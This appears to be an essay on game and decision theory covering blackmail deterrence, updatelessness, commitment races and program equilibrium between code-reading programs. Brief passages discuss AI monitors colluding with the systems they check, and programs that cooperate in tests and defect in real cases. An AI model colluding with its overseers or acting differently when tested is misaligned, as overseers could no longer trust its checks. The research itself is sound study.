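A third person can deter the Baron. The post gives the Countess a brother, the Archduke, who promises to shoot the Baron if he blackmails her or reveals the affair unprompted, but not if he keeps quiet. If the Baron takes the Archduke's strategy as given, he keeps quiet. But the Baron must learn of the promise before he binds himself, because after that he can only choose which penalty to suffer.

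### Two versions of the exception

FAWS, a commenter on *The Blackmail Equation*, suggested paying only irrational blackmailers. He began by asking what would stop the Countess from committing herself first. He then worded his exception in two ways, apparently meaning the second to summarize the first.

The longer version excludes only blackmailers who made themselves irrational because of the exception. In the shorter version, she pays only "irrationally blackmailing agents who were never deliberately modified into such by anyone". The two versions therefore treat some blackmailers differently. Every blackmailer in the table would threaten her whatever she did.

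| How the blackmailer became so stubborn | Longer version | Shorter version |
|---|---|---|
| He was born that way | Pay | Pay |
| He changed himself to exploit her exception | Refuse | Refuse |
| He changed himself years ago to bargain with merchants | Pay | Refuse |
| His employer hypnotised him to exploit her exception | Pay | Refuse |
| He copied a habit that spread because victims pay | Pay | Pay |

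The shorter version is better against the employer, who could otherwise send her one hypnotised servant after another. But it also makes her refuse the man who hardened himself against merchants. He was not thinking of her, so refusing him deters nobody like him and costs her 90 more than paying.

Neither version covers a blackmailer who copied the habit from others. Nobody deliberately changed the last blackmailer, but he would not be blackmailing her if earlier victims had refused.

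### Does it matter who commits first?

Another commenter objected that the first to commit wins. If the Baron has already bound himself, the Countess gains nothing by committing herself afterwards, because she knows he will carry out the threat. A third replied that there is no "first", since how an agent will act in each situation is already a fact about the agent, whether or not it has announced anything.

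FAWS resolved part of the dispute by distinguishing two kinds of commitment. A person can make a specific commitment, such as never to pay this Baron, only after she has thought of the situation. It then matters whether she commits before she learns of his commitment, because afterward an exception in just this one case seems rational to her. But she could instead make a general commitment to act in whatever way she would, in hindsight, most want to have committed to. FAWS called this commitment "fully general" and pointed out that its exact timing does not matter if she makes it before she and the Baron learn about each other.

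FAWS thought people should also make specific commitments, for their psychological effect. He doubted that he could always keep one himself. For example, he said he loses his nerve if he has considered a plan but has to act before he has steeled himself to carry it out.

Decision theorists call a similar idea updatelessness. An updateless person follows the policy she would have chosen before learning anything about her situation. The usual example is a puzzle called counterfactual mugging. A stranger who can predict people perfectly tosses a coin. If it lands heads, he gives £10,000 to anyone who would have paid him £100 on tails. It lands tails, and he asks for £100.

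Someone who considers only what she can still gain will keep her money. Before the toss, though, a policy of paying was worth 0.5 × £10,000 − 0.5 × £100 = £4,950 on average, so an updateless person pays. FAWS said that he would pay too, even if the stranger had tossed the coin a thousand years ago, because all that would matter is when he learned about it.

An updateless Countess judges a policy of refusal as if she did not yet know whether a committed Baron would turn up. When the alternative is paying everyone, she refuses if she expects fewer than one Baron in ten to threaten her whatever her policy, and she keeps refusing even when one of them does. If she expects more than one in ten, she pays. Being updateless therefore keeps her from abandoning a policy of refusal, but is not enough to make her adopt one.

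The Baron can be updateless too. Before he knows which Countess he will meet, he may calculate that threatening all of them is best, which is true if fewer than one in eleven would refuse. He will then keep to his threat when he meets one who refuses.

### Commitment races

*The Commitment Races problem* describes what happens when both sides see the advantage of committing first. It concerns consequentialists, defined here as agents who choose only by expected results and ignore how their present incentives came about. The post calls them both bullies and cowards because they threaten anyone who seems likely to give in, and they give in to credible threats themselves unless they have a reputation to protect.

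Which commitment comes "first" depends on when the agents learn of it, not on when it is made. When an agent makes a choice, it submits to whatever commitments it has learned of so far. For example, suppose the Baron binds himself on Monday and the Countess vows on Friday never to pay a blackmailer. If she has heard about his commitment by then, a consequentialist Countess would not make the vow, because she would lose 90. If she has not heard, she may make it, and their commitments will conflict. But if the Baron had correctly predicted her vow on Sunday, he would not have bound himself. She would then have won the race to commit first, even though she made her vow five days after his prediction.

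An agent that becomes updateless makes many commitments at once, so it has an incentive to become updateless early, when it knows least about which commitments are wise. The post compares this to the centipede game, in which two players take turns choosing whether to stop or continue. Both gain if they continue for a long time, but each wants to stop just before the other does.

Even agents that only want to protect themselves can end up in disaster. In the post's example, two artificial general intelligences each resolve to resist and heavily punish bullies. One considers it bullying to demand more than the Nash bargaining solution, while the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution as its threshold. When they meet many years later, they go to war.

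These two ideas of fairness can lead to very different splits. Suppose the first side can take any amount *x* from 0 to 10, which leaves the second with 10 − *x*/2, and both get nothing if they don't agree. The Nash solution maximises the product of their gains, *x*(10 − *x*/2), so the first gets 10 and the second gets 5. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of the most it could hope for. That maximum is 10 for both, so each gets 6.67. If the first side uses the Nash solution and the second uses Kalai–Smorodinsky, the first will consider a demand for 10 fair, but the second will consider any demand above 6.67 bullying.

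*The Commitment Races problem* argues that even if threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people today, an AI system could commit itself much more easily than a person can, by altering its own code. As a toddler, a friend of the author's used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, and she was lucky that she could not bind herself to do it. The author resolved to be updateless when he first heard of the idea, and is now glad that he had no means of committing himself. He is not certain that commitment races will be a serious problem.

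Yudkowsky is more optimistic and expects superintelligent systems to be clever enough to avoid these races. Soto, in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024), thinks this does not follow. He agrees that updatelessness is right for someone who only wants the best average result by her prior (her initial beliefs). But he argues that updateless agents will probably do worse on average in complex environments, because they more often fail to coordinate and their priors can become trapped.

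A Countess could fall into such a trap if she is sure from the start that only 2 per cent of Barons would threaten her regardless, and that any others who seem so stubborn are pretending. She therefore refuses everyone. If the true share is 30 per cent, she loses 30 on average, instead of the 10 she would have lost by paying. After each ruinous refusal, she concludes that the Baron was pretending and that she was right to resist, so she never discovers her mistake.

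### Rocks with ultimatums

The simplest possible winner of a commitment race is a rock with an ultimatum, which makes one demand and cannot respond to anything. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* argued that such rocks have no power in practice. It reasoned that they are either no more intelligent than real rocks or were made by someone more intelligent, in which case the negotiation is with their maker.

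The post also denied that intelligent agents have to hurry to commit. An agent has to commit before it reads the other side's commitment, and before it has spent so much computing power on the decision that the other side can no longer work out what it decided. Both deadlines leave it time to think carefully first.

Its solution was the pair of blind commitments to a share of a pie, with a limited punishment for greed. Cutting the other side down to 49 per cent would not deter gamblers, so each side destroys an extra half point for every point of its own shortfall.

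Suppose someone demands 70 per cent in the hope of meeting an opponent who asks for only 30. He meets one who demands 51. If the opponent only cuts him down to 49, he has lost nothing by his greed, because a demand for 51 would have left him with 49 as well. With the further punishment on both sides, his final share *x* and the opponent's share *y* have to satisfy

*x* = 49 − 0.5(51 − *y*) and *y* = 30 − 0.5(70 − *x*).

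He gets 28 per cent and the opponent gets 9. A demand for 51 would have left each with 47. The gamble is now worthwhile only if more than half of his opponents would ask for 30, ignoring any part of the pie that neither side claimed.

On 13 April 2025, the author gave this solution a 75 per cent chance of working. On 16 April, he reported that it had a flaw, because rocks might still win if they became rocks without knowing that anyone would yield to them.

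A commenter had offered a different reason to refuse an unfair offer, which is that refusing punishes the earlier decision to be unfair. On this view, it doesn't matter that the rock can no longer decide anything, because someone chose to make it and refusal discourages that choice.

The post's author asked how this could work if the rock's maker has a simpler mind than the person who refuses, and so cannot predict her. It seemed impossible to him at first, but he then suggested that a complicated mind may decide partly by simple procedures, which a simpler mind can imagine. A Baron who could never reproduce the Countess's reasoning might still guess that proud people don't pay. The author concluded that the commenter's account might be better than his own, although he had become less sure that commitment races end fairly at all.

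The reply is convincing if the maker was hoping for payment. He may not have known that the Countess would yield to a rock, but he may have guessed that people usually do. If so, he would have guessed differently if people generally refused. So an exception for makers who did not know excuses too many of them. As with ignorant Barons, she should yield only to rocks that would have existed even if everyone refused, such as a boulder that rain has loosened from a hillside.

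But she may not be able to tell whether a boulder came loose on its own or somebody pushed it, and a maker who bears none of the rock's losses can keep trying even if she refuses many times.

### Refusing some of the time

The Countess could also refuse at random, just often enough to make threats unprofitable, instead of always paying or always refusing a given kind of blackmailer. Decision theorists usually explain this strategy with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum, such as $10, and both get nothing if the other refuses.

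A responder who thinks $5 each is fair could refuse anything less. This gives the proposer no reason to offer less, but she gets nothing if he does so anyway. She does better by accepting a low offer with a probability that leaves him slightly less than $5 on average. If he offers $4 and keeps $6, she accepts with a probability just under 5/6, since 6 × 5/6 = 5.

| Offer | Proposer keeps | She accepts just under | Her average payoff |
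|---|---|---|---|
| $4 | $6 | 83% | $3.33 |
| $3 | $7 | 71% | $2.14 |
| $2 | $8 | 63% | $1.25 |
| $1 | $9 | 56% | $0.56 |

A proposer who knows this does best by offering $5. If he has committed himself to offering $4, the responder will accept most of the time, but he will earn less on average than he would have by offering $5. The responder does not need to find out whether he is a person or a rock, or what he knew, because she treats every $4 offer the same way.

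The method also makes disagreements about fairness less damaging. In the earlier example, the Nash side demands 10 and the other side thinks 6.67 would be fair. If the second side accepts with a probability of just under two thirds, they agree about two times in three instead of never.

The same calculation works for blackmail. The Baron's threat is unprofitable if the Countess refuses slightly more often than one time in eleven. Against a Baron who threatens her regardless, she then loses

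10/11 × 10 + 1/11 × 100 = 18.2

on average, compared with 100 if she always refuses. Profit-seeking Barons stay away in both cases, provided they know her policy. If 10 per cent of Barons would threaten her whatever she did, she loses 1.8 on average under this policy, but 10 if she refuses everyone or pays everyone. The policy is better than paying everyone as long as fewer than 55 per cent of Barons are that stubborn.

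Under this policy, unlike the exception for ignorant Barons, her response does not depend on what the Baron knew, so he gains nothing by leaving her letters unopened. And a Baron who really has not heard of her policy does her much less harm than he would if she always refused.

But the Countess needs to know what the Baron stands to lose. If he would lose only 20 by revealing the affair, she has to refuse one time in three. If she still refuses only one time in eleven, he earns 7.3 on average. The Baron therefore has a reason to exaggerate how much the scandal would hurt him. Someone uninvolved in the affair may lose nothing by revealing it, so any chance of payment attracts him unless making the demand would itself harm him. If she has no idea what a threatener would lose, her only safe policy is to refuse every time.

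She also has to intend to follow the dice. When the letter arrives, she would lose 10 by paying and 100 by refusing, so she will be tempted to pay even if the throw requires her to refuse. If the Baron expects that, her odds no longer deter him.

Another difficulty arises if the proposer can make a second offer. Suppose he first asks for $9 of the $10, then offers an equal split if the responder refuses. He gets $9 five times in nine and $5 otherwise, an average of about $7.20. She can prevent this by refusing any later offer that is no better than fair, but he may have an honest reason to return, such as discovering that the deal is worth more to him than he thought. She would then miss a bargain they both wanted.

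### The same argument for the blackmailer

All these policies of refusal work by making the blackmailer adapt to his victim, but a blackmailer can use the same reasoning to make his victim adapt to him. Parfit came close to this objection when he observed that a threat-ignorer could be a threat-fulfiller who has threatened to ignore other people's threats.

Suppose the Baron and the Countess can each adopt a flexible policy, which depends on the other's policy, or one that does not. A flexible Baron threatens the Countess only if she would pay him, and a flexible Countess pays only if the Baron would threaten her whether or not she would pay. The Baron's payoff is listed first.

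| | Countess refuses regardless | Countess is flexible |
|---|---|---|
| **Baron threatens regardless** | −100, −100 | 10, −10 |
| **Baron is flexible** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Each side does best if the other adapts to it. The Countess therefore wants a reputation for refusing whatever happens, and the Baron wants one for always making the threat. By the same logic that advises victims never to give in to threats, blackmailers should never be deterred by people who say they will not give in. If both sides follow this advice, they get the worst outcome.

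The table is not perfectly symmetrical. A stubborn Baron risks 100 to gain 10, so he should become flexible if he thinks that more than one Countess in eleven refuses regardless, which favours the victims. But refusing regardless never earns a Countess more than being flexible against a given Baron, and she loses 90 more by it against a stubborn one. As long as there are no stubborn Barons, flexible Countesses do just as well as those who refuse regardless, so they may become common. A Baron who then becomes stubborn earns 10 from each of them.

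The exception in the comments on *The Blackmail Equation* was meant to combine the advantages of both policies. The Countess would be flexible towards Barons who were always going to threaten her and inflexible towards those who became stubborn for profit. But the Baron could make a similar exception, sparing Countesses who were born stubborn and threatening any who had made themselves stubborn to deter him. Each would then need to know why the other was stubborn, and would want to hide their own reasons.

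Cooperation does not necessarily favour the victims of blackmail. If a hundred Countesses shared the cost of each refusal, each would pay 1 per refusal, less than the 10 she would lose by paying the blackmailer. But blackmailers could also form a fund to compensate their members for ruinous threats.

### Threats that introduce a new idea

An updateless person may face a kind of opponent she had never thought of when she chose her policy. In Chicken, again, suppose the first driver can predict the second driver's policy and chooses his action before she does. He dares only if he expects her to swerve. If he knows she will dare whatever he does, he swerves and she gets 1.

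Suppose that a share *p* of first drivers are reckless and always dare. A policy of always daring then gives the second driver 1 − 11*p* on average. If she instead swerves whenever the first driver dares, the ordinary first drivers dare too, and she gets −1. Always daring is the better policy if *p* is below 2/11, or about 18 per cent.

If she has never considered that reckless drivers exist, she will choose to dare. Then she sees the first driver dare and realises that they might. If she keeps to her policy because she has already chosen it, she crashes into every reckless driver she meets. An open-minded version of updatelessness lets her revise it. She asks what share of drivers she would have assumed were reckless if she had thought of the possibility at the start, and follows the policy that would have been best on that assumption. If her answer is 25 per cent, she swerves.

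An ordinary driver who foresees this can exploit her. He dares so that she thinks of reckless drivers and swerves. She gets −1, but she would have got 1 against him if she had never thought of them.

One defence of her policy is that she does no worse than someone who had thought of reckless drivers from the beginning, since that person would also have assumed a share of 25 per cent and swerved. But her policy can turn the race to commit into a race to put alarming ideas into other people's heads. If she stopped yielding to such ideas whenever an opponent might profit from them, she would crash into the drivers who really are reckless.

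### Voiding commitments that people reveal too early

Another approach is to remove the reward for committing first. Suppose everyone makes commitments through a public registry, and each commitment stays provisional for a minute after its maker publishes it. Before the minute is up, the maker files a sealed decision to confirm or withdraw it. He may make that decision depend on another person's only if his commitment takes effect later than theirs.

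For example, suppose one driver publishes a commitment to dare, and another publishes the same commitment one second later, before he has seen the first. In ordinary Chicken they would crash. In the registry, the later driver can file a decision to withdraw if the first driver confirms. The first driver confirms, so the later one withdraws and both survive.

The first driver has no reason to confirm his decision early, because the registry lets anyone who learns of a final decision before it takes effect cancel the commitment. If he shows his decision to the second driver to frighten him, the second driver cancels it. A commitment cannot influence anyone who does not know of it, and the registry uses this usual weakness of threats as a safeguard by keeping each commitment uncertain until both sides have had time to discover that they are about to collide.

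A driver might get around the rule by announcing his decision in public and paying a trusted agent to seal and file it for him. Nobody else can prove what the agent filed, so nobody can cancel the commitment, but people who trust the agent will believe the announcement. The registry also works only if everyone uses it. A Baron who can bind himself more easily through his own lawyer, with no provisional period, will do that instead.

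## Programs that read each other before they act

The registry lets people read each other's commitments before they take effect. Computer programs could go further by reading each other's code before choosing their actions. A program's response can then depend on its opponent's strategy itself, instead of on evidence about what the opponent knew.

### Cooperating only with a copy

The usual example is the prisoner's dilemma, which the two firms with secret discounts played every month. Suppose they play it only once, with the same payoffs. A firm cooperates by keeping its price high and defects by offering a discount.

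| | Second firm cooperates | Second firm defects |
|---|---|---|
| **First firm cooperates** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **First firm defects** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

Each firm earns 1 more by defecting, whatever the other does, so in the ordinary game both defect and earn 0.

In 2004, the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz studied a version in which each player submits a program that reads the other player's program and then acts on its own player's behalf. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) describes one of his programs, CliqueBot, which cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise.

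If both firms submit CliqueBot, each earns 2. If one firm submits a different program, the other firm's CliqueBot defects, and the first firm earns 0 if its program defects or −1 if it cooperates. Neither firm can therefore gain by changing only its own program. Tennenholtz called such a pair a program equilibrium. Two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium, so reading each other's code makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it.

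A firm that has read the other's CliqueBot would still earn 1 more by defecting, so it needs a program to bind it to its promise to cooperate. Its threat to defect needs no binding, because defecting is in its own interest anyway. The Baron needed help only with his threat.

### An opponent who hides his code

A firm might try to escape CliqueBot's condition by refusing to show its code. If CliqueBot defects against every program it cannot read, the firm earns at most 0, instead of the 2 it could have earned. But if CliqueBot cooperates with programs it cannot read, the firm defects and earns 3, so every firm has a reason to hide its code.

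A program can sometimes cooperate with unreadable opponents without encouraging them to hide. If it does so with probability *h*, a firm that hides and defects earns 3*h* on average, so hiding is worthwhile only if *h* is above two thirds. The lenient program still loses 1 each time it cooperates with a hidden defector.

A program gains 1 by defecting against an unreadable opponent, so unlike the Countess with her ignorant Barons, it has no reason to make an exception.

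*Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) allows a player to refuse to make his action depend on the other players' programs. Those programs can respond to the refusal but not to the action he then takes, so he cannot avoid punishment by refusing to take part and promising to behave well.

Punishment makes a player show his code only if he would lose more from being punished than he gains from secrecy. A firm loses 2 by hiding its code, so if the code contains a trade secret worth 2.5, the firm will hide it and accept the punishment. Punishment also cannot make a firm show its code if it has no reliable way to do so, even if it is willing.

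### Programs that reason about each other

CliqueBot cooperates only with an exact copy of itself. If two firms write the same rule in slightly different words, their programs defect against each other. Suppose there are four ways to write the rule and each firm picks one at random without knowing the other's choice. Their programs match one time in four, so each firm earns 0.5 on average. DiGiovanni and Clifton raise a similar concern about AI systems. If developers do not coordinate, one system may be unable to verify that another's commitment meets its conditions.

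The firms could instead make their actions depend on each other's actions, as when each promises to cooperate if the other does. In Bastianello and Ismail's *Conditional strategy equilibrium* (2021), a strategy is a function from the other players' actions to one's own. If each firm copies the other, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both consistent with their strategies, and the model selects mutual cooperation because the firms prefer it. If one firm copies the other and the second does the opposite of what the first does, no pair of actions is consistent with their strategies. The basic model then gives each firm a disagreement payoff at least as bad as any outcome of the original game.

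Bastianello and Ismail prove that, with two players, such strategies can support an outcome if and only if it gives each player at least his security level. The firms' security level is 0, so they can sustain mutual cooperation or mutual defection, but not an outcome in which one exploits the other. The model does not explain how two programs, each waiting for the other to act, would find the consistent outcome.

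One approach uses logical proof. Duclaux and colleagues study DupocBot, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation", which searches for a proof of at most *k* symbols that the other program will cooperate with it. DupocBot cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. Because the proof system can prove only true statements, no program can defect against DupocBot and still get it to cooperate.

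DupocBot can cooperate with a copy of itself, even though each copy seems to need a proof about the other's search for a proof. If there were a short enough proof that both cooperate, both would find it and cooperate. The proof system can reproduce this reasoning, so it can prove that if the statement "both cooperate" has a short proof, the statement is true. A version of Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, shows that such a statement does have a short proof if *k* is large enough.

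CupodBot is more trusting and cooperates unless it can prove that the other program will defect. Duclaux and colleagues settled the open question of what happens when it meets DupocBot with the same limit on proof length. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" everywhere turns each program into the other, and turns any proof into another of the same length, so the programs must take opposite actions. Since DupocBot never cooperates with a defector, it defects and earns 3, while CupodBot cooperates and loses 1.

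CupodBot also defects against its own copy, because a proof that both will defect is self-fulfilling in the same way. So although CupodBot cooperates by default, it scores 0 against a copy of itself, while DupocBot scores 2.

### Revealing a secret only to the right program

In these examples, the firms' only private information is their programs. DiGiovanni and Clifton add private facts, such as the strength of an army. A player can reveal such a fact or withhold it, but cannot give false evidence. Each player submits a commitment device that reads the other players' devices and determines both how he acts and to whom he reveals his private facts.

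*Commitment games with conditional information revelation* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2022), an earlier version of their paper, illustrates this with two countries that disagree over territory. Suppose the territory is worth 1 and the first country offers the second a share. If the second refuses, they fight, which costs each side 0.1. The second country has a 70 per cent chance of winning if its army is strong and a 30 per cent chance if it is weak. The first country thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the second's army is strong.

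The second country also has a weak point in one of two places. If the first country made a sneak attack on the right place, it would gain 0.1 and the second country would lose 0.2. If it attacked the wrong place, it would lose 0.15, so it does not risk a guess. Inspectors could measure the army's strength, but they would also discover the weak point.

Without inspections, the first country offers 0.2, the least a weak opponent would accept. A strong opponent refuses this offer, and they fight. On average, the first country gets 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.44, which is more than the 0.4 it would keep by offering 0.6, enough to satisfy a strong opponent. The table shows what each country gets when the second is strong.

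| | First country | Second country |
|---|---|---|
| **No inspection** | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| **Inspection without conditions** | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| **Inspection only if the first country binds itself** | 0.3 | 0.7 |

If the second country lets the inspectors in unconditionally, it gets a better offer but loses more when the first country attacks its weak point, so it prefers war. But its device can let them in on the condition that the first country has bound itself not to attack and to offer a share equal to the second's chance of winning. Both then gain 0.1 compared with war. A weak opponent also gets 0.3 instead of 0.2, and the first country's average rises from 0.44 to 0.46.

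A weak country would like to pass for a strong one and collect 0.7, but the inspectors prevent this. If the inspectors could measure strength without finding the weak point, the device would not have to set conditions. Strong countries would let them in, so a refusal would reveal weakness, as in a market where sellers can prove quality.

### What these devices can sustain

DiGiovanni and Clifton's main result is a folk theorem, the usual name for a theorem about the full range of payoffs that players can sustain in equilibrium. Their devices can sustain any payoffs that meet two conditions:

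- Some joint plan, which may use a shared random signal, produces these payoffs on average when the players know each other's private facts.
- Each player, knowing only his own private facts, expects at least as much as he could get if the others did their best to hold him down.

No other payoffs are possible in equilibrium.

To sustain such a plan, each player submits an agreed device, which checks whether the others have submitted theirs. If everyone has, the devices share their owners' private facts and carry out the plan. If one player has submitted something else, the other devices share their owners' facts only among themselves and punish him.

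Players must keep their facts from anyone who might break an agreement, because he might otherwise be able to avoid the punishment. Suppose a player gets 3 by keeping an agreement. If he breaks it, his best option is to raid the other player's store, which is equally likely to be in either of two places. He gets 4 if he searches the right place and nothing otherwise. He will therefore break the agreement if he knows where the store is, but keep it if he has to guess, because guessing gets him only 2 on average.

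Withholding information therefore protects the conditional strategy instead of defeating it, but only if the device checks the other player's device before it reveals the location. DiGiovanni and Clifton compare their devices with those in a 2012 paper by Michael Peters and Balázs Szentes. The 2012 devices reveal their owners' information to everyone and punish anyone who does not do the same. They can sustain fewer outcomes, because a punisher is easier to exploit once his opponent has all his information.

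If each device waits to determine whether the other will reveal its information, the process can become circular. The agreed devices avoid this by checking which device the other player submitted, not what that device will do. But like CliqueBot, they cannot cooperate with a different device, even if it would behave the same way.

DiGiovanni and Clifton therefore also built a program that simulates its opponents. They based it on an earlier program by Caspar Oesterheld, which cooperates outright with a small probability *ε* and otherwise simulates how the other program would act against it and copies that action. When two copies of Oesterheld's program play each other, each simulation starts another until one cooperates outright. Every earlier simulation then copies that action, so the two programs always cooperate. In the firms' game, a program that always defects earns only 3*ε* against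 Oesterheld's, or 0.03 if *ε* is 1 per cent.

The version for private information also has to decide what to reveal, and it correlates the random cooperation of all its copies so that the simulations end. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that a player who deviates can gain no more than

*u* × (1/(1 − *ε*)² − 1),

where *u* is the highest payoff in the game. With *ε* at 1 per cent, this is about 2 per cent of *u*. The programs must not know whether they are in a simulation, because a program that knew could cooperate there and defect in the real game.

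### Showing part of a program

A player may reveal something about his program without revealing all of it. In Duclaux and colleagues' model, a program receives a list of probabilities for what the other program might be. It cooperates if the programs it would cooperate with have a total probability of at least *α*, called the caution parameter. With a higher *α*, the program cooperates only on stronger evidence.

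Transparency here is the share of uncertainty about the other program's identity that the information removes. It is 0 when the information reveals nothing about the identity and 1 when it identifies the program. If eight programs are equally likely, learning which half of the list contains the right one gives a transparency of one third, because identifying the program takes three such halvings.

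Duclaux and colleagues tested eight programs, including DupocBot and CupodBot, in a prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs used here. One kind of information made it hard to distinguish programs that behaved alike, and another made it hard to distinguish programs with similar code. The table gives the lowest transparency at which the researchers found an equilibrium with full cooperation.

| Caution | Information about behaviour | Information about code |
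|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

They also simulated populations in which programs that earned more became more common. At or above the threshold, every population ended in full cooperation, although mutual defection remained an equilibrium. Below it, none did, and almost all ended in mutual defection. With information about behaviour, however, populations in three narrow ranges of transparency kept cycling and cooperated about 20 per cent of the time.

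Hiding part of a program therefore doesn't always prevent cooperation. With a caution of 0.8 and information about behaviour, the programs can cooperate even when they lack about half of that information. But if they require certainty, any doubt prevents cooperation, much as a little noise can remove the leader's advantage in Bagwell's game.

These thresholds come from a small set of simple programs. Two of the matches also depend on an assumption about an unsolved problem in logic, which is how long a proof must be to show that a search for another proof will fail. Under the opposite assumption, full cooperation still appears at high transparency, but each level of caution no longer has a single threshold.

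Duclaux and colleagues also prove, more generally, that if both players can always change their actions without changing what the other sees, equilibria without randomising can only produce the equilibrium outcomes of the ordinary game. In the prisoner's dilemma, both players therefore defect. For example, a firm might test another's program on sample cases before trusting it. If the program can tell these cases from the real one, it can cooperate in every test and still defect in the real case.

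They study transparency because AI systems assigned to check each other might collude. Cooperation like that in their experiments would then be harmful, and a supervisor might want to limit what the systems can learn about each other. They expect transparency to have a similar effect on large language models, but they did not test any.

### Threats between programs

A program that reads other players' commitments can also threaten those players. *Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?* (Landis and Schwartzbach, 2023) studies irrevocable commitments that can depend on what others have committed to. Smart contracts, programs that run on a blockchain outside their creators' control, can make such commitments.

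Committing first is usually an advantage, as it was for the Baron and the Countess. In one example, a man gets a woman's coin by first committing himself to trigger a nuclear catastrophe unless she hands it over.

A commitment can be useless if it is made last, even if everyone expects it. Landis and Schwartzbach describe a game in which one player threatens a second, and a third wants the second to resist. The third could help by committing in advance to an action that is worse for himself but makes resistance less harmful to the second. If he can commit only after the others, they know he will choose what is best for himself, so the second gives in.

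Landis and Schwartzbach call a game "Stackelberg resilient" if such commitments, made in any order, do not change its equilibrium payoffs. They compare two contracts that hold a buyer's payment until a seller delivers an item, and find that only one is resilient.

In the other, a buyer who falsely claims that the item did not arrive loses a deposit. Suppose the item is worth 100 to her, the price is 60 and the deposit is 10. She gains 40 from an honest trade. The seller can commit to sending the wrong item unless she binds herself to dispute a correct delivery. She gives in, because losing the deposit still leaves her with a gain of 30, while a failed trade leaves her with nothing. The seller earns the same either way, so this attack requires a seller who would harm her if it cost him nothing.

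A player can escape some conditional threats by keeping his commitment secret. British prime ministers write secret "letters of last resort" that tell submarine commanders what to do if a nuclear attack destroys the government. Landis and Schwartzbach imagine an enemy who can read the letter and has already ordered his submarines to attack if it calls for retaliation. The prime minister must then either provoke an attack or leave the country without a deterrent. If the enemy cannot read the letter, he cannot make his attack depend on what it says.

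He could order an attack unless the prime minister publishes a letter that forbids retaliation. This would punish secrecy, as a program does when it defects against hidden code. But the secret letter may order retaliation, so the attack could destroy him too. The threat to punish secrecy is therefore much less credible than in the prisoner's dilemma, where a firm always gains by defecting.

### Whether the code is genuine

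A firm could display CliqueBot and secretly run a program that defects. If the other firm detects the fake with probability *d*, and defects when it does, the cheating firm earns 3(1 − *d*) on average, compared with 2 for running the real CliqueBot. Inspection therefore deters cheating only if it catches more than one fake in three. DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledge that the need to prove which code controls a player's behaviour is a practical obstacle to program equilibrium.

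Showing the code can also reveal the private facts that a conditional device is meant to protect. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest keeping a player's strategy code separate from his private information. Alternatively, AI systems could put copies of themselves in a secure box, where the copies read each other's full code and report only what their devices permit. If a copy tries to send out anything else, the box deletes everything inside. The box removes the need for a mediator, but both sides still have to trust it.

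Cooperation can fail even between honest firms if only one program arrives. Suppose both submit CliqueBot, but the first firm's code gets lost. The second firm's program receives no code and defects, while the first firm's program reads an exact copy of itself and cooperates. The second firm earns 3, so it has a reason to block the first firm's code. The programs could require confirmation that each has read the other, but a confirmation can get lost too, as it did between the two partners' computers.

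If one firm's code is permanently unreadable, the firms cannot cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma. The firm with unreadable code can switch to defecting without the other noticing, so it defects, and the other firm does the same. Duclaux and colleagues prove that, in any equilibrium without randomisation, a player who can always make such undetectable changes plays a best response to the other's action.

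In Chicken, a driver may benefit if only his code is readable, because the other driver's program can see that the first driver's program always dares, and swerve. The other driver would rather submit a program that reads nothing, but he cannot use his code to prove this because nobody can read it.
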